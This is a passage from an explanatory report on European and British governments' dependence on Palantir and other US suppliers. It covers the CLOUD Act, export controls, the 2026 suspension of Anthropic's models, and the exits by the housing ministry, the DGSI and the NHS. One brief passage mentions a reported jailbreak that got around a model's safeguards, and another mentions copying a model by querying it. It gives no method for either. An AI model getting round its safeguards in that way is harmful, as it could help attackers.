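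An agency can also estimate how much work switching would take by rebuilding one tool on another product. The city could have two engineers do this with the tool that checks claims like Novak's. If they need eight weeks, that is 16 engineer-weeks, so 25 similar tools would take about 400, or nine engineers for a year. The later tools might go faster because they can reuse connections already built. NHS England tests every year whether it can recover the platform after an outage, but because the test restores the same platform, it doesn't show whether the tools would run on another.

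Rehearsing a change of supplier can save an agency money even if it stays, provided the current supplier believes it would leave. If better preparation cut the invented ministry's cost of moving from £20 million to £12 million, the most its current supplier could charge, calculated over five years, would fall from £18.5 million to £16.7 million a year.

Exit dates also matter, because a right to leave is of little use without time to find and install a replacement. To leave in March 2027, the NHS had to tell Palantir by December 2026, according to Powell. The New Arab's *UK says to end Palantir health service contract in 2029* reports that the tender for a replacement is due to take about 18 months. europeanpowell writes that, according to the campaign group Foxglove, the contract obliges Palantir to provide up to 24 months of support after it ends. If so, the NHS could have used the break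 clause and still had the company's help until March 2029, when the extended contract now ends.

The new timetable is tight too. The tender will start in the second half of 2027. If it takes 18 months, a July start would leave about three months for the move before Palantir's contract ends in March 2029, while an October start would mean the tender finished in April, after the contract had ended. NHS England (2023) allowed 12 months for its last such move, which was between two Palantir systems. The current contract still has two optional one-year extensions, which could keep Palantir in place until March 2031.

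## Dependence on a foreign supplier

A contract can require a supplier to keep a platform running until its replacement is ready, but the supplier's own government can forbid it to do so. Governments discuss this danger as part of digital sovereignty, which is a state's practical ability to control, keep running and replace the technology it relies on. The term covers several risks, and a measure against one may do nothing about the others.

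| Risk | What would have to happen | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign authorities get data | A court orders a company that can reach the data to disclose them | Whoever can read the data: the host, the software's operator or support staff |
| The service or its updates stop | A government forbids supply, or the supplier ends it | The host for a sudden stop, the software maker for updates, the model's owner for AI functions |
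| Supplier staff read the data | An engineer has an account with enough rights | The agency, if it issues the accounts and keeps the logs |
| Political pressure | A foreign government can credibly threaten to cut off the service | Whoever could keep the service running without the supplier |
| Loss of skill | The agency stops doing the work itself | The agency, through hiring and training |

Jana Novak's city might own the machines that store her file, rent the software from one company, send her letters to a language model run by another, and let engineers abroad log in to make repairs. The machines, the software, the language model and the repair work could each fall under a different country's laws.

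### What the CLOUD Act allows

Much of the European worry about data access concerns the CLOUD Act, which the US Congress passed in March 2018. Microsoft had refused to hand over data that it kept on a server in Ireland for a US drugs investigation, and an appeals court sided with the company in 2016. The act ended the dispute by requiring providers to disclose data in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever the data are stored.

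The US Department of Justice's *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* (2019) argues that the Act gave investigators no new power. The department wrote it partly to reassure foreign governments, but the legal scholars Swire and Daskal largely agree in their independent guide to the Act. They think Microsoft would probably have lost at the Supreme Court even without the Act.

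Suppose American prosecutors suspect J. Novák of laundering money through a bank in New York and want his address history from the city's platform. To get it from the supplier, they have to meet several conditions:

- American courts must have jurisdiction over the supplier. They have it over Palantir, but not over a company that operates only in Europe. For a European company with American customers, it depends on how much business it does there.
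- The supplier must offer a communication service, or computer storage or processing for the public.
- The suspected crime must be one that American courts can try.
- An independent judge must find probable cause that a specific crime has occurred and that the place to be searched holds evidence of it. The warrant must describe the data, and the government may not use it to collect data in bulk. Weaker standards apply to basic account details.
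- The supplier must have the data in its possession, custody or control.

A supplier could argue that a platform built for one government isn't a service to the public. That argument might not help much, because the law's definition of a communication service is broad, and courts can also subpoena ordinary records that a company with a US presence controls abroad.

The supplier can ask the court to cancel the order, for example because complying would break another country's law. It may also warn the city unless a court has forbidden it to. Prosecutors can instead ask the government of the city's country for help under a treaty, which can take many months.

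The Act covers only criminal investigations. American intelligence agencies work under separate laws, so the conditions above are a poor guide to what those agencies could obtain.

Many other countries claim similar powers over companies within their reach. The US Department of Justice lists Britain, France, Denmark, Norway and Spain among them. A British agency that replaces an American supplier with a French one may therefore only change which foreign court can issue the order. The French company Thales also does business in America, including maintaining fingerprint software for the Department of Homeland Security, so buying from it might not put the data out of American reach.

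### What local hosting and encryption change

Storing the data in London or Berlin doesn't protect them from such an order if the supplier can still read them. What matters is which data the supplier can actually get at:

| Arrangement | What the supplier could hand over |
|---|---|
| The supplier hosts readable data, in any country | All of it |
| The supplier stores encrypted copies and only the city has the key | Unreadable files |
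| The city hosts the data and the supplier's engineers have remote accounts | Arguably whatever those accounts can open |
| The city hosts the data and the supplier only sends updates | Little beyond fault reports and its own business records |

If the city rents its machines from Amazon or Microsoft, that company could receive an order as well.

Encryption keys that only the customer holds protect backups and stored copies much better than they protect a working data-integration platform. Investigators face a real obstacle when only the customer can decrypt the data, and the US Department of Justice acknowledges that the agreements it signs with other countries under the Act don't solve this problem. But a platform has to read names and dates of birth to link Jana Novak with J. Novák. While it runs, the decrypted records are in some machine's memory, and whoever operates that machine can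 in principle read them.

The city gets the strongest protection if it runs the software on its own machines and lets no outsider log in, but it then has to do its own repairs. If it needs the supplier's engineers, it can give each one a named account that expires after the job and keep the access log where they can't edit it. An update could still copy data out, by accident or by design, so someone also has to test updates and monitor what leaves the network.

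### Whether NHS records could end up in American hands

NHS England admitted that some Palantir staff could see identifiable patient records, which added to fears about the CLOUD Act. Critics argue that American authorities can order an American company to hand over records it has access to. The Economist's article in the Hindustan Times says this seems unlikely in practice, because the information stays with the hospital trust, which remains the data controller, and because engineers have neither the permission nor the access to browse it for other purposes.

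This reply's point about the data controller is weak. Swire and Daskal warn foreign lawyers not to confuse "controller", a term from data protection law, with "control" in American litigation, which courts decide on the facts of each case. A trust can be the controller under British law while an American court finds that Palantir has enough control over the same records that it must produce them.

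The argument about access is stronger, though the admission shows that it doesn't apply to every engineer. A lack of permission under British law wouldn't settle the matter either, but it would give Palantir grounds to contest an order.

The warrant rules are the best reason to think a mass disclosure is unlikely. Prosecutors have to name a crime and describe the evidence, so they can't use the Act to ask for the records of everyone in England. An order for one suspect's hospital records is more plausible. Patients therefore have little reason to fear that a foreign government will use this law to collect the whole database, but a trust shouldn't promise them that no American court could ever order the release of their files.

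### Nearly three weeks without Anthropic's newest models

In June 2026, the US government showed how quickly it can interrupt a service that foreigners use. The American company Anthropic had just released two language models, Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, for a limited group. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), a Commerce Department order on 12 June required it to suspend access for every foreign national, including those living in the US and those on its own staff.

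Anthropic turned both models off for everyone, including Americans. According to S&P Global (2026), it did so because it was difficult to tell American users from foreign ones at that scale. The company's other models kept working.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 June | Commerce demands a licence for foreign access, and Anthropic turns off both models |
| 26 June | Commerce lets selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again |
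| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic begins to restore access |

About 100 organisations benefited from the partial easing, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). These were American bodies that run or defend critical infrastructure, so for a few days a US power company could have regained access to the model while a Danish one could not. News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026) reports that even after 30 June, Mythos 5 returned only to vetted American organisations. The model had never been widely available, so it is hard to tell how much foreign users lost.

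Officials acted after Amazon passed on a warning about a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards that might help hackers. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and that other companies' models could find the same software flaws. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a congressional hearing in July that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risk.

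The legal basis was new and doubtful. This was the first known use of export controls against a particular advanced AI model, according to a note by the American law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) also calls the use unprecedented. American export rules apply to sending technology abroad or releasing it to a foreigner in the United States. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a user who types a question and gets an answer never receives the model itself, and that the department had earlier treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department could answer that users can copy much of a model's ability by asking it a great many questions and training another model on the replies.

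A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged the order, and the department lifted the controls a week later. Customers had already lost the service by then, so the weakness of the legal case for the order did little to help them. Kessler also told Congress that such a letter doesn't need formal approval from the departments of State, Defense and Energy, which review ordinary export licences. Officials responsible for alliances therefore didn't have to agree before allied users lost access.

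### What an order like this would do to a data platform

The effect on a government's data-integration platform would depend on which layer was affected. Palantir's AIP connects a customer's data to other companies' models. If the city had used Fable 5 to summarise claimants' letters, the summaries would have stopped late that Friday evening, European time, but caseworkers could still have searched the records and seen Novak's score of 74.

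The city might not have known that it depended on Fable 5. Greenberg Traurig points out that some software switches to the newest model automatically, and that a supplier's product may use a model without the customer noticing. The city could have switched to Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model that was still available, but it would then have had to check whether that model's summaries left out important facts, such as a letter saying that the second adult had moved out.

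Losing the platform itself would be worse. A supplier that hosts it can turn it off the same day. If the city runs the platform on its own machines, the software keeps working unless it has to contact the supplier to renew a licence, but the supplier no longer sends security fixes. The next time the format of the residents' register changes, the platform's connection to it breaks, and the city needs someone who can repair it.

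The doubts about the Anthropic order may not protect such a customer. Sending a software update to a server in Britain is a much more ordinary export than answering a question, so American officials would have a stronger legal case for stopping updates than they had for stopping access to Fable 5.

This doesn't show that Washington would cut off Palantir's European customers. The June order applied to two new models and was prompted by a fear of hacking, and the US would harm its own military plans if it disabled software that NATO uses. But Kessler told Congress that AI companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit who gets their models. In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, Reddie (2026) expects that the line between exporting technology and giving access to it will keep blurring, which would expose more services to such orders.

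### Switzerland, Denmark and Spain

Some European governments have decided that the risk is too high, at least for new purchases. The Swiss military repeatedly rejected Palantir's software on national-security grounds, according to Brommersma and Cadwalladr. Those grounds could include American access to data, engineers with too many access rights, or loss of the service in a crisis. Local hosting would reduce only some of these risks. Switzerland is neutral and outside NATO, so it gives up less than an alliance member would by choosing software that its neighbours don't use.

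Denmark is the clearest case of a government refusing a system because of political pressure. It was in advanced talks about a major purchase of Palantir's technology and dropped it after Donald Trump's threats against Greenland, a self-governing part of the Danish kingdom. A government that depends on a foreign service may give way in a dispute to avoid losing it, so a threat to cut off the service can work without being carried out. Even if Denmark had hosted the software in Copenhagen with its own keys, it would still have needed updates from a company that must obey American orders.

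Denmark's decision did not end its dependence on Palantir. Danish police already use the company's software, and Danish military officers may encounter Maven when they work at NATO headquarters. Refusing a new purchase is much easier than removing a system that people rely on, so the decision reflects Denmark's judgment of an additional risk and does not imply that it considers every existing use too dangerous.

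Pedro Sánchez's government in Spain has required state companies to exclude Palantir from future tenders, according to iPress' account of Politico's reporting. Brommersma and Cadwalladr add that Spain is declining to renew its only government contract with the company. These reports describe the decision but not the security analysis behind it. A ban on one company leaves state firms free to buy from another American supplier, which would have to obey the same courts and export orders. A rule about who can read the data and who can switch off the service would protect Spain better if its concern is American law, but the ban makes more sense if its concern is Palantir's own conduct or politics.

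### The case for keeping American suppliers

Defenders of Palantir's contracts point out that governments depend far more on other American companies. The NHS uses Microsoft for email, video calls, cloud computing and, increasingly, AI. It has just bought 500,000 licences for Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Oracle is the NHS's largest supplier of patient-record systems. Ben Moores, who advised Britain's defence secretary on procurement until last year, told The Economist that, among his worries, Palantir "wouldn't even make my top 100".

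If Microsoft's services stopped, staff throughout the NHS would lose their email, whereas most trusts don't use even the most popular tool on Palantir's platform. A health minister with a limited budget for backup systems should probably start with email and patient records. Still, depending heavily on one company isn't a reason to become dependent on another, and a data-integration platform influences officials' decisions more than an email service does.

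Sir Tom Copinger-Symes, a retired British general, warns that inferior technology could get soldiers killed, and asks whether Britain would buy "the third-best tank just because it's British". But he advises colleagues not to buy an American supplier's entire range. Admiral Pierre Vandier, the NATO commander responsible for modernising the alliance's forces, said in May 2026 that as far as he knew, Palantir had no real competitor, and he sees no workable alternative for AI on the battlefield.

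This argument depends on how likely the foreign platform is to stop working and whether the army has a backup, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a foreign platform does 100 units of useful work in a war and a domestic one does 80. If the foreign platform has probability q of stopping and the army has no backup, its expected output is 100 × (1 − q), which is better than the domestic platform's as long as q is below 20 percent. If the army keeps a simple backup that does 50 units, the expected output rises to 100 − 50q, and the foreign platform is better as long as q is below 40 percent.

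In a war that the US is fighting on the same side, q is probably tiny, and the better software is clearly the better choice. In a confrontation with the US over Greenland, q could exceed either limit. Copinger-Symes and the Danish government may therefore both be right, because they have different conflicts in mind. With these numbers, an army that has a backup can use the better product while accepting twice the risk of losing it. But comparing plans only by their average result ignores that a commander may prefer 80 units for certain to a gamble that sometimes leaves him with none.

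Compatibility with allies is another reason to buy what they buy, but two armies with different products can also exchange target lists if both follow the same data standards. Patrick Moreau, one of the architects of Thales' Artemis system, says that Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands and several other countries have shown interest in a product that meets NATO standards and that they control themselves. He is selling that product, and interest in it doesn't show that it works, so his claim doesn't refute Vandier's. But it suggests that some allies see compatibility as a separate question from whether to use an American supplier.

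Vandier's judgement also covers one demanding use. An anonymous Europol official said that Palantir works very well for customers who must connect enormous amounts of data, but that his agency wasn't one of them. He thought the alternatives were not much worse in many situations. An agency that wants to search its own case files may lose little by choosing the second-best product, even if an army would lose a lot.

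### Palantir's position

Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, says Europeans mix some legitimate technical concerns with fearmongering. *Palantir chief says France's digital sovereignty push 'backfiring'* (Kitson, 2026) reports his view that people without the expertise to judge technology are making the decisions. *Palantir's clash with Europe exposes the limits of technological sovereignty* (Oren, 2026) reports that he told European journalists on 27 November that those responsible for innovation policy either lacked competence or avoided difficult choices.

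Karp says he has no commercial motive because Palantir has a very small presence in France and isn't really trying to expand there. That is hard to accept for Europe as a whole, where Palantir does far more business. He has also claimed that without its products, Europe would have rampant terrorism and results "10 times worse", but he gave no evidence for that figure.

His strongest point is about what he calls sovereignty in name only, when governments hire a non-American company that then runs American or Chinese closed models. The Anthropic order supports this point, because a European platform that relied on Fable 5 would have lost the functions that depended on it on 12 June, just as Palantir's customers would have. To avoid this, a government needs a model it can run on its own machines, or at least two models from different countries that it has tested on the same task.

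### What a domestic supplier doesn't solve

A domestic supplier is subject to the customer's own courts and is less likely to stop supplying because of a foreign order. It can still raise its prices, keep its code secret, go bankrupt or be bought by a foreign company. It may also be small. ChapsVision, the French company due to replace Palantir at France's internal-security agency, had revenue of €200 million last year, about a twentieth of Palantir's. A small supplier may listen more closely to a government that provides much of its income, but it has fewer engineers to send if two customers have an emergency on the same day.

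Buying from domestic companies keeps some skills in the country. Olivier Dellenbach, ChapsVision's chief executive, argues that digital sovereignty will remain an empty phrase unless governments buy more from European companies. He would benefit from that, but domestic companies need customers to gain the experience that Palantir has built up over two decades.

Using a domestic supplier does not necessarily build the agency's own skills. If ChapsVision's engineers write every matching rule and repair every connection, the agency's staff learn no more than they would if Palantir's engineers did the work. When the contract ends, the knowledge stays in France but not in the agency. Novak's city would be safer with an American platform that its own engineers can run for six months without help than with a domestic one that none of its staff understand.

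## What happened when governments tried to replace a system

Britain's housing ministry has replaced Palantir's software with a system that its own staff built. France's domestic intelligence agency, the DGSI, has chosen a French successor but still uses Palantir, and the NHS in England has put off its exit until 2029. In the fourth case, which concerns a single component, the US government barred Anthropic from its contracts after Palantir had built Anthropic's language models into its products.

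### How the housing ministry left Palantir

In March 2022 the British government invited the public to take in refugees from Ukraine. The housing ministry needed a way to share data with the Home Office, which issues visas, and with councils, which check the hosts. Palantir set up a system in nine days and waived an estimated fee of £3.25 million for the first six months, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the Homes for Ukraine scheme* (2023).

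The contract, DLUHC's *Palantir Order Form* (2022), promised the equivalent of up to four full-time engineers for the six months and let either side leave on one month's notice. The ministry was therefore free to leave when the trial ended in September 2022. But it had no other system, it had trained councils to use this one, and it feared that removing it would disrupt the checks that protect refugees. It gave Palantir a one-year contract worth £4.5 million without competition.

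Officials already thought that other products would be cheaper and that the ministry should plan to switch. In early 2023 they considered two alternatives. They could commit to maintaining their own system for years, or pay to move the data to a commercial product that might arrive late or work badly. A delay could have put unaccompanied children at risk. The ministry renewed the existing contract for another year at £5.5 million. It had also admitted that the first award broke procurement rules, though it thought the continuing need for a system justified the award.

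The two paid contracts total £10 million before VAT, or £12 million with it, which fits Dark's figure of over £10 million. The auditors' figures stop in September 2024, and the ministry stayed with Palantir for another year.

Staff at the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government (MHCLG) began building a replacement for the Homes for Ukraine data system in the summer of 2024 and launched it in September 2025, according to MHCLG Digital's *From emergency to sustainability* (2026). They limited the first version to essential features and moved three years of data in phases. After a test migration in July 2025, MHCLG's *Homes for Ukraine data migration survey* (2025) asked users separately which data were missing and which were wrong. The second question matters because a record with an old address is harder to spot than a missing record.

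### Why this system was fairly easy to rebuild

The Homes for Ukraine software mostly tracked applications, checks and arrivals. It combined Home Office data on applications, Border Force data on arrivals and the public's offers of rooms, according to MHCLG Digital's *Homes for Ukraine* (2024), and councils added the results of their checks. People often call it a refugee-matching system, and the original contract did provide for matching requests with offers of housing, but the National Audit Office found that in practice the government played no direct role in creating matches.

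MHCLG's *Data sharing* lists the four checks that councils record in the new system: whether the accommodation exists, whether it is suitable, whether the host has passed a criminal-record check and is suitable, and whether the guests have arrived. None of these needs a risk score or a ranking, so the engineers had much less hidden logic to reconstruct than they would have had with a system like the one that scored Jana Novak's claim.

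The ministry had also used the software only for the Ukraine scheme. A minister told the House of Lords in December 2022 that it held no unrelated data, according to Parallel Parliament's *Department for Levelling Up, Housing and Communities* (2022). Part of the service ran outside Palantir's software. Made Tech, a British software company, describes a web service with its own database that sent data to Foundry through an API, a defined connection between two programs. Engineers can connect such a service to a new system without rebuilding it.

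The scheme had brought 159,400 people to Britain by December 2024, and councils throughout England had to enter data. A system can therefore serve many people and still be simple to replace if it does only a few things for each of them.

### What the ministry gained

MHCLG Digital reports savings of "millions of pounds a year" in running costs but doesn't state what the new system cost to build. Assuming Palantir would have kept charging £5.5 million a year, the saving is at most that amount, and "millions" suggests it is at least £2 million.

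If 20 people worked on the replacement for 14 months and each cost £100,000 a year, the build would have cost about £2.3 million. Savings of £2 million a year would cover that in 14 months, and savings of £4 million a year in seven. The ministry would save money overall in either case, as long as the refugee scheme continues or another service can reuse the software. Scottish and Welsh councils, which had their own systems, are preparing to join.

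The ministry quotes users who find the new system easier to navigate, but it chose those quotes itself, and in April 2026 it was still preparing for an assessment by outside experts. Some of the old problems had little to do with Palantir. Councils didn't have to report when a refugee moved to another host within the same area, so the ministry couldn't say accurately where everyone lived. New software will have the same gap unless the reporting rules change.

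When the ministry renewed with Palantir in 2022 and 2023, its reasons were sound, because it had no replacement either time. It stopped using Palantir roughly 13 to 15 months after it began building its own system. If it had begun in September 2022 and worked at the same speed, it would have finished one to three months after the first paid contract ended, and a short extension would have covered the gap. The ministry would have avoided nearly two years of fees, roughly £10 million at the 2023 price, minus the cost of running its own system.

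That calculation relies on hindsight. In 2022 councils' needs were still changing, and nobody knew how long the war or the scheme would last. But while the danger to refugees was a reason to keep Palantir until a replacement worked, it was no reason for the ministry to delay building one.

### France has searched for six years

The DGSI turned to Palantir after the terrorist attacks of 2015. The contract was supposed to be temporary, but the agency renewed it three times between 2019 and 2025, according to Cryptoast's *Le français ChapsVision remplace Palantir pour nos services de renseignement* (2026). It now runs until 2028.

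On 16 June 2026 the prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, announced that the French company ChapsVision would take over with its platform, ArgonOS. The Star's *Palantir faces growing continental backlash* (2026) reports that this came four days after Washington restricted foreign access to American technology, in an order that made Anthropic turn off two of its models. *L'américain Palantir vs le français ChapsVision* (Ferjou and Dulin, 2026) reports that six years of discreet competition preceded the choice of ChapsVision, so the order may explain the timing of the announcement but not the choice itself.

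The announcement also came only six months after the latest renewal (Stanciuc, 2026, *France’s intelligence service is dropping Palantir for a homegrown rival*). Lecornu's office told reporters that the selection process was still under way when the agency renewed. This is plausible, since an agency that hunts terrorists can't let its main analysis tool lapse while it compares products. But the renewal lasts until 2028, which suggests that officials also expected a slow handover.

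ChapsVision is still finishing ArgonOS for the DGSI. A French security source said that the agency would keep using Palantir until then because it can't risk disruption. Kitson reports that deployment should take several months or more, while Mediafax's Romanian report *Lovitura Europei pentru SUA* puts the whole process at several years. Both estimates could be right, because analysts might start using ArgonOS long before they can do without Palantir. A complete takeover therefore looks unlikely before 2028, when Palantir will have held its "temporary" role for about 13 years.

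ChapsVision was founded in 2019, so the DGSI could not have chosen it when the agency first needed help, and the company was only about a year old when the search began. Waiting gave a French competitor time to grow, which is a reasonable defence of the early renewals. However, a state that wants a domestic supplier can also speed up that growth by giving young companies smaller jobs first.

The cost of the change and the number of people who use the system are unclear. Journal du Net's *ChapsVision* (2026) reports that ArgonOS will equip much of the French administration, not only the DGSI. The government may therefore be able to spread the cost, but many agencies would also depend on one fairly small company. If ChapsVision misses its deadlines, the DGSI will be negotiating another extension in 2028 with a supplier it has publicly dismissed.

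### The French–German plan

France has a separate plan for its armed forces. The Franco-German Defence and Security Council (2026) agreed at Nörvenich, Germany, on 17 July 2026 to cooperate more closely in six areas. President Emmanuel Macron and Chancellor Friedrich Merz also signed a declaration on a "European sovereign digital backbone" for defence, according to *France and Germany pledge to build a European rival* (Stanciuc, 2026). The backbone would combine data from satellites, drones, radar and intercepted signals into one picture for commanders.

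France and Germany agreed only to explore building a rival to Palantir, although headlines called this a pledge to build one. Their declaration names a French system, Arcadia, and adds "comparable German solutions". The Next Web's *Berlin fears France’s Palantir rival is a new dependency, Politico reports* describes that wording as diplomatic and the decision as still open. Officials in Berlin worry about replacing dependence on an American supplier with dependence on a French one.

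The worry has some basis, because the two countries' joint fighter-jet project collapsed earlier in 2026 after years of quarrels between Dassault Aviation and Airbus over how to divide the work. Software is easier to divide than an aircraft, since France and Germany could agree on data formats and each buy its own product. But sharing only formats would save less than developing one platform together. The plan changes nothing soon for the DGSI, because it concerns military command and has no product to install.

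### The NHS decision and the missing clause

On 16 November 2026 the health minister James Frith told MPs that Palantir would run the NHS platform until March 2029. Two parliamentary committees had called for the contract to end, and a break clause would have allowed that in 2027. Frith promised a tender that would favour open standards and give British technology more room, though foreign companies may bid. According to Stan (2026), in *UK to end Palantir’s NHS data platform contract in 2029, not now*, he did not say whether Palantir may bid. Palantir might therefore continue its work after March 2029, since it could win the new tender, as it won the one in 2023.

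Ministers defend the extension as a way to protect patients' care. Foxglove replies that the contract's support clause, which it says runs for up to 24 months, would have done that anyway. europeanpowell relays this claim without quoting the clause, and the exact wording decides who is right. Four things would need checking:

- Does "support" mean running the whole platform for every hospital, or only answering questions and handing over data?
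- What would the NHS pay for it?
- Can the NHS insist on the full 24 months, or is that the most Palantir might agree to?
- May hospitals add users and tools during that time?

If the clause obliges Palantir to run everything at the current price, the ministers' only remaining argument for an extension is that hospitals would stop investing in a platform with no future. Ministers were right to extend if the clause covers only help with the handover, because hospitals that schedule operations on the platform would otherwise have had to find a replacement by March 2027. The two extra years would cost £94 million at the contract's average of about £47 million a year, so the public should be told which reading is correct, and NHS England could do that by publishing the clause.

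Both sides pay less attention to the tender's start date, which affects the outcome at least as much. An 18-month tender that began in December 2026 would finish in June 2028 and leave nine months for the move, compared with about three at best under Frith's plan. The housing ministry needed more than a year to build and fill a much simpler system. The government could have started the tender early whether or not it used the break clause, although officials need some time to write meaningful requirements for open standards.

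europeanpowell, citing Foxglove, adds that Palantir's chief lobbyist told MPs the extension was a certainty. If the company believed that, the break clause gave the NHS little bargaining power over the price. Palantir welcomed the decision and said it would invest more in Britain over the next two years.

### Changing the language model inside Palantir's products

The US case began with a dispute over how the military could use Claude. Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use it for mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons. The Trump administration declared the company a supply-chain risk and barred it from government contracts, and Anthropic sued, according to Bloomberg's *Palantir Looks to Expand Beyond Anthropic After Pentagon Spat* (2026).

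The order also affected Palantir, whose Maven targeting system used Claude. On 12 March 2026, while the lawsuit was still open, Alex Karp said that Palantir's products "are integrated with Anthropic" and would "probably" work with other models in future. It remains unclear how long the replacement took or whether it is complete.

Replacing the AI model is in principle a much smaller job than replacing Palantir. The data, the ontology and the users' screens stay where they are, and Palantir's AI platform already connects to models from several companies. The slow part is finding out whether the new model does the work as well. Staff wrote their instructions to suit the old model, and the same instructions may produce worse summaries with the new one.

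Jana Novak's city would face this problem if it had to change the model that summarises claimants' letters. Suppose both models summarise the same 200 letters. The old model leaves out an important fact in 4 of them and the new one in 10, including 2 letters on which both fail. Only the old model therefore fails on 2 letters, and only the new one on 8. If the models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would still happen by chance about 11 percent of the time, so the result would be worrying but not conclusive. If the city tested 1,000 letters and found the same proportions, the split would be 10 to 40, which would be very unlikely to happen by chance if the models were equally good.

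An army has to repeat such tests for every task in which a wrong answer matters. It would have to run them again if a court or a new government allowed Anthropic back, so agencies may keep the second model even after the reason for switching is gone. The Pentagon could forbid Claude, but unlike the other three customers, it depended on its supplier, Palantir, to connect the new model.

### What one completed exit can show

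The table puts the four cases side by side. "Unclear" marks points on which there is no reliable public figure to compare.

| | Housing ministry | DGSI | NHS England | Pentagon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the software does | Tracks refugees' applications and checks on hosts | Analyses intelligence | Connects hospital data and helps plan care | Helps analysts inside Palantir's products |
| Users | Ministry, Home Office, English councils | Unclear | 139 live trusts | Unclear |
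| Data sources | Three main feeds, plus councils' entries | Unclear | Each trust's own systems | 179 in one command's Maven in 2024 |
| Who builds the replacement | The ministry's staff | ChapsVision | Not yet chosen | Palantir, with another company's model |
| Time | 13 to 15 months to build | Six years to choose, deployment unfinished | 18-month tender planned | Unclear |
| Cost of the change | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
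| Result so far | Claimed savings of millions a year | Palantir stays for now | Palantir stays to 2029 | Other models expected in March 2026 |

Some features of the housing ministry's exit can't explain its success by themselves, because customers that have not left share them. The ministry could end its first contract on a month's notice, but it still didn't leave in 2022, and the NHS had a break clause that it didn't use. The ministry's source data stayed with the Home Office and other bodies, just as NHS trusts keep their own patient systems under the platform.

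Two differences look more important. The ministry's system had one narrow purpose, so there were few rules to rebuild. The ministry also paid a team to build the replacement while the old system was still running, so it had something to test before its exit date. France is now also having a replacement built while its old system runs. The NHS has not reached that stage, and its timetable puts the choice of a supplier close to the day the old contract ends.

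Even this is a guess from one success. The ministry also had staff with three years' experience of the scheme, its own officials thought the price was too high, and the service's workload had probably eased since the first months of the war. With only one completed exit, nobody can separate the effects of these factors. Nor can the four cases provide a useful success rate. Reporters wrote about them because they were politically interesting, and three are unfinished, so counting those as failures would be wrong. Even if the four were a random sample with one success, the true success rate could be anywhere between about 1 and 81 percent.

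A few smaller cases fit the idea that narrow systems are easier to leave. In 2024, the Cabinet Office dropped a Palantir tool for monitoring flows across the border, and the five East Midlands police forces ended their trial. But it is easier to stop using a tool than to keep the same service running on different software.

Following every contract, including those that officials renewed without publicity, would give better evidence. europeanpowell has compiled a table of 34 British contracts, extensions and trials with Palantir. For each one, a researcher could record how many databases it connected, when the customer began work on an alternative, and whether the customer left, stayed or bought more.
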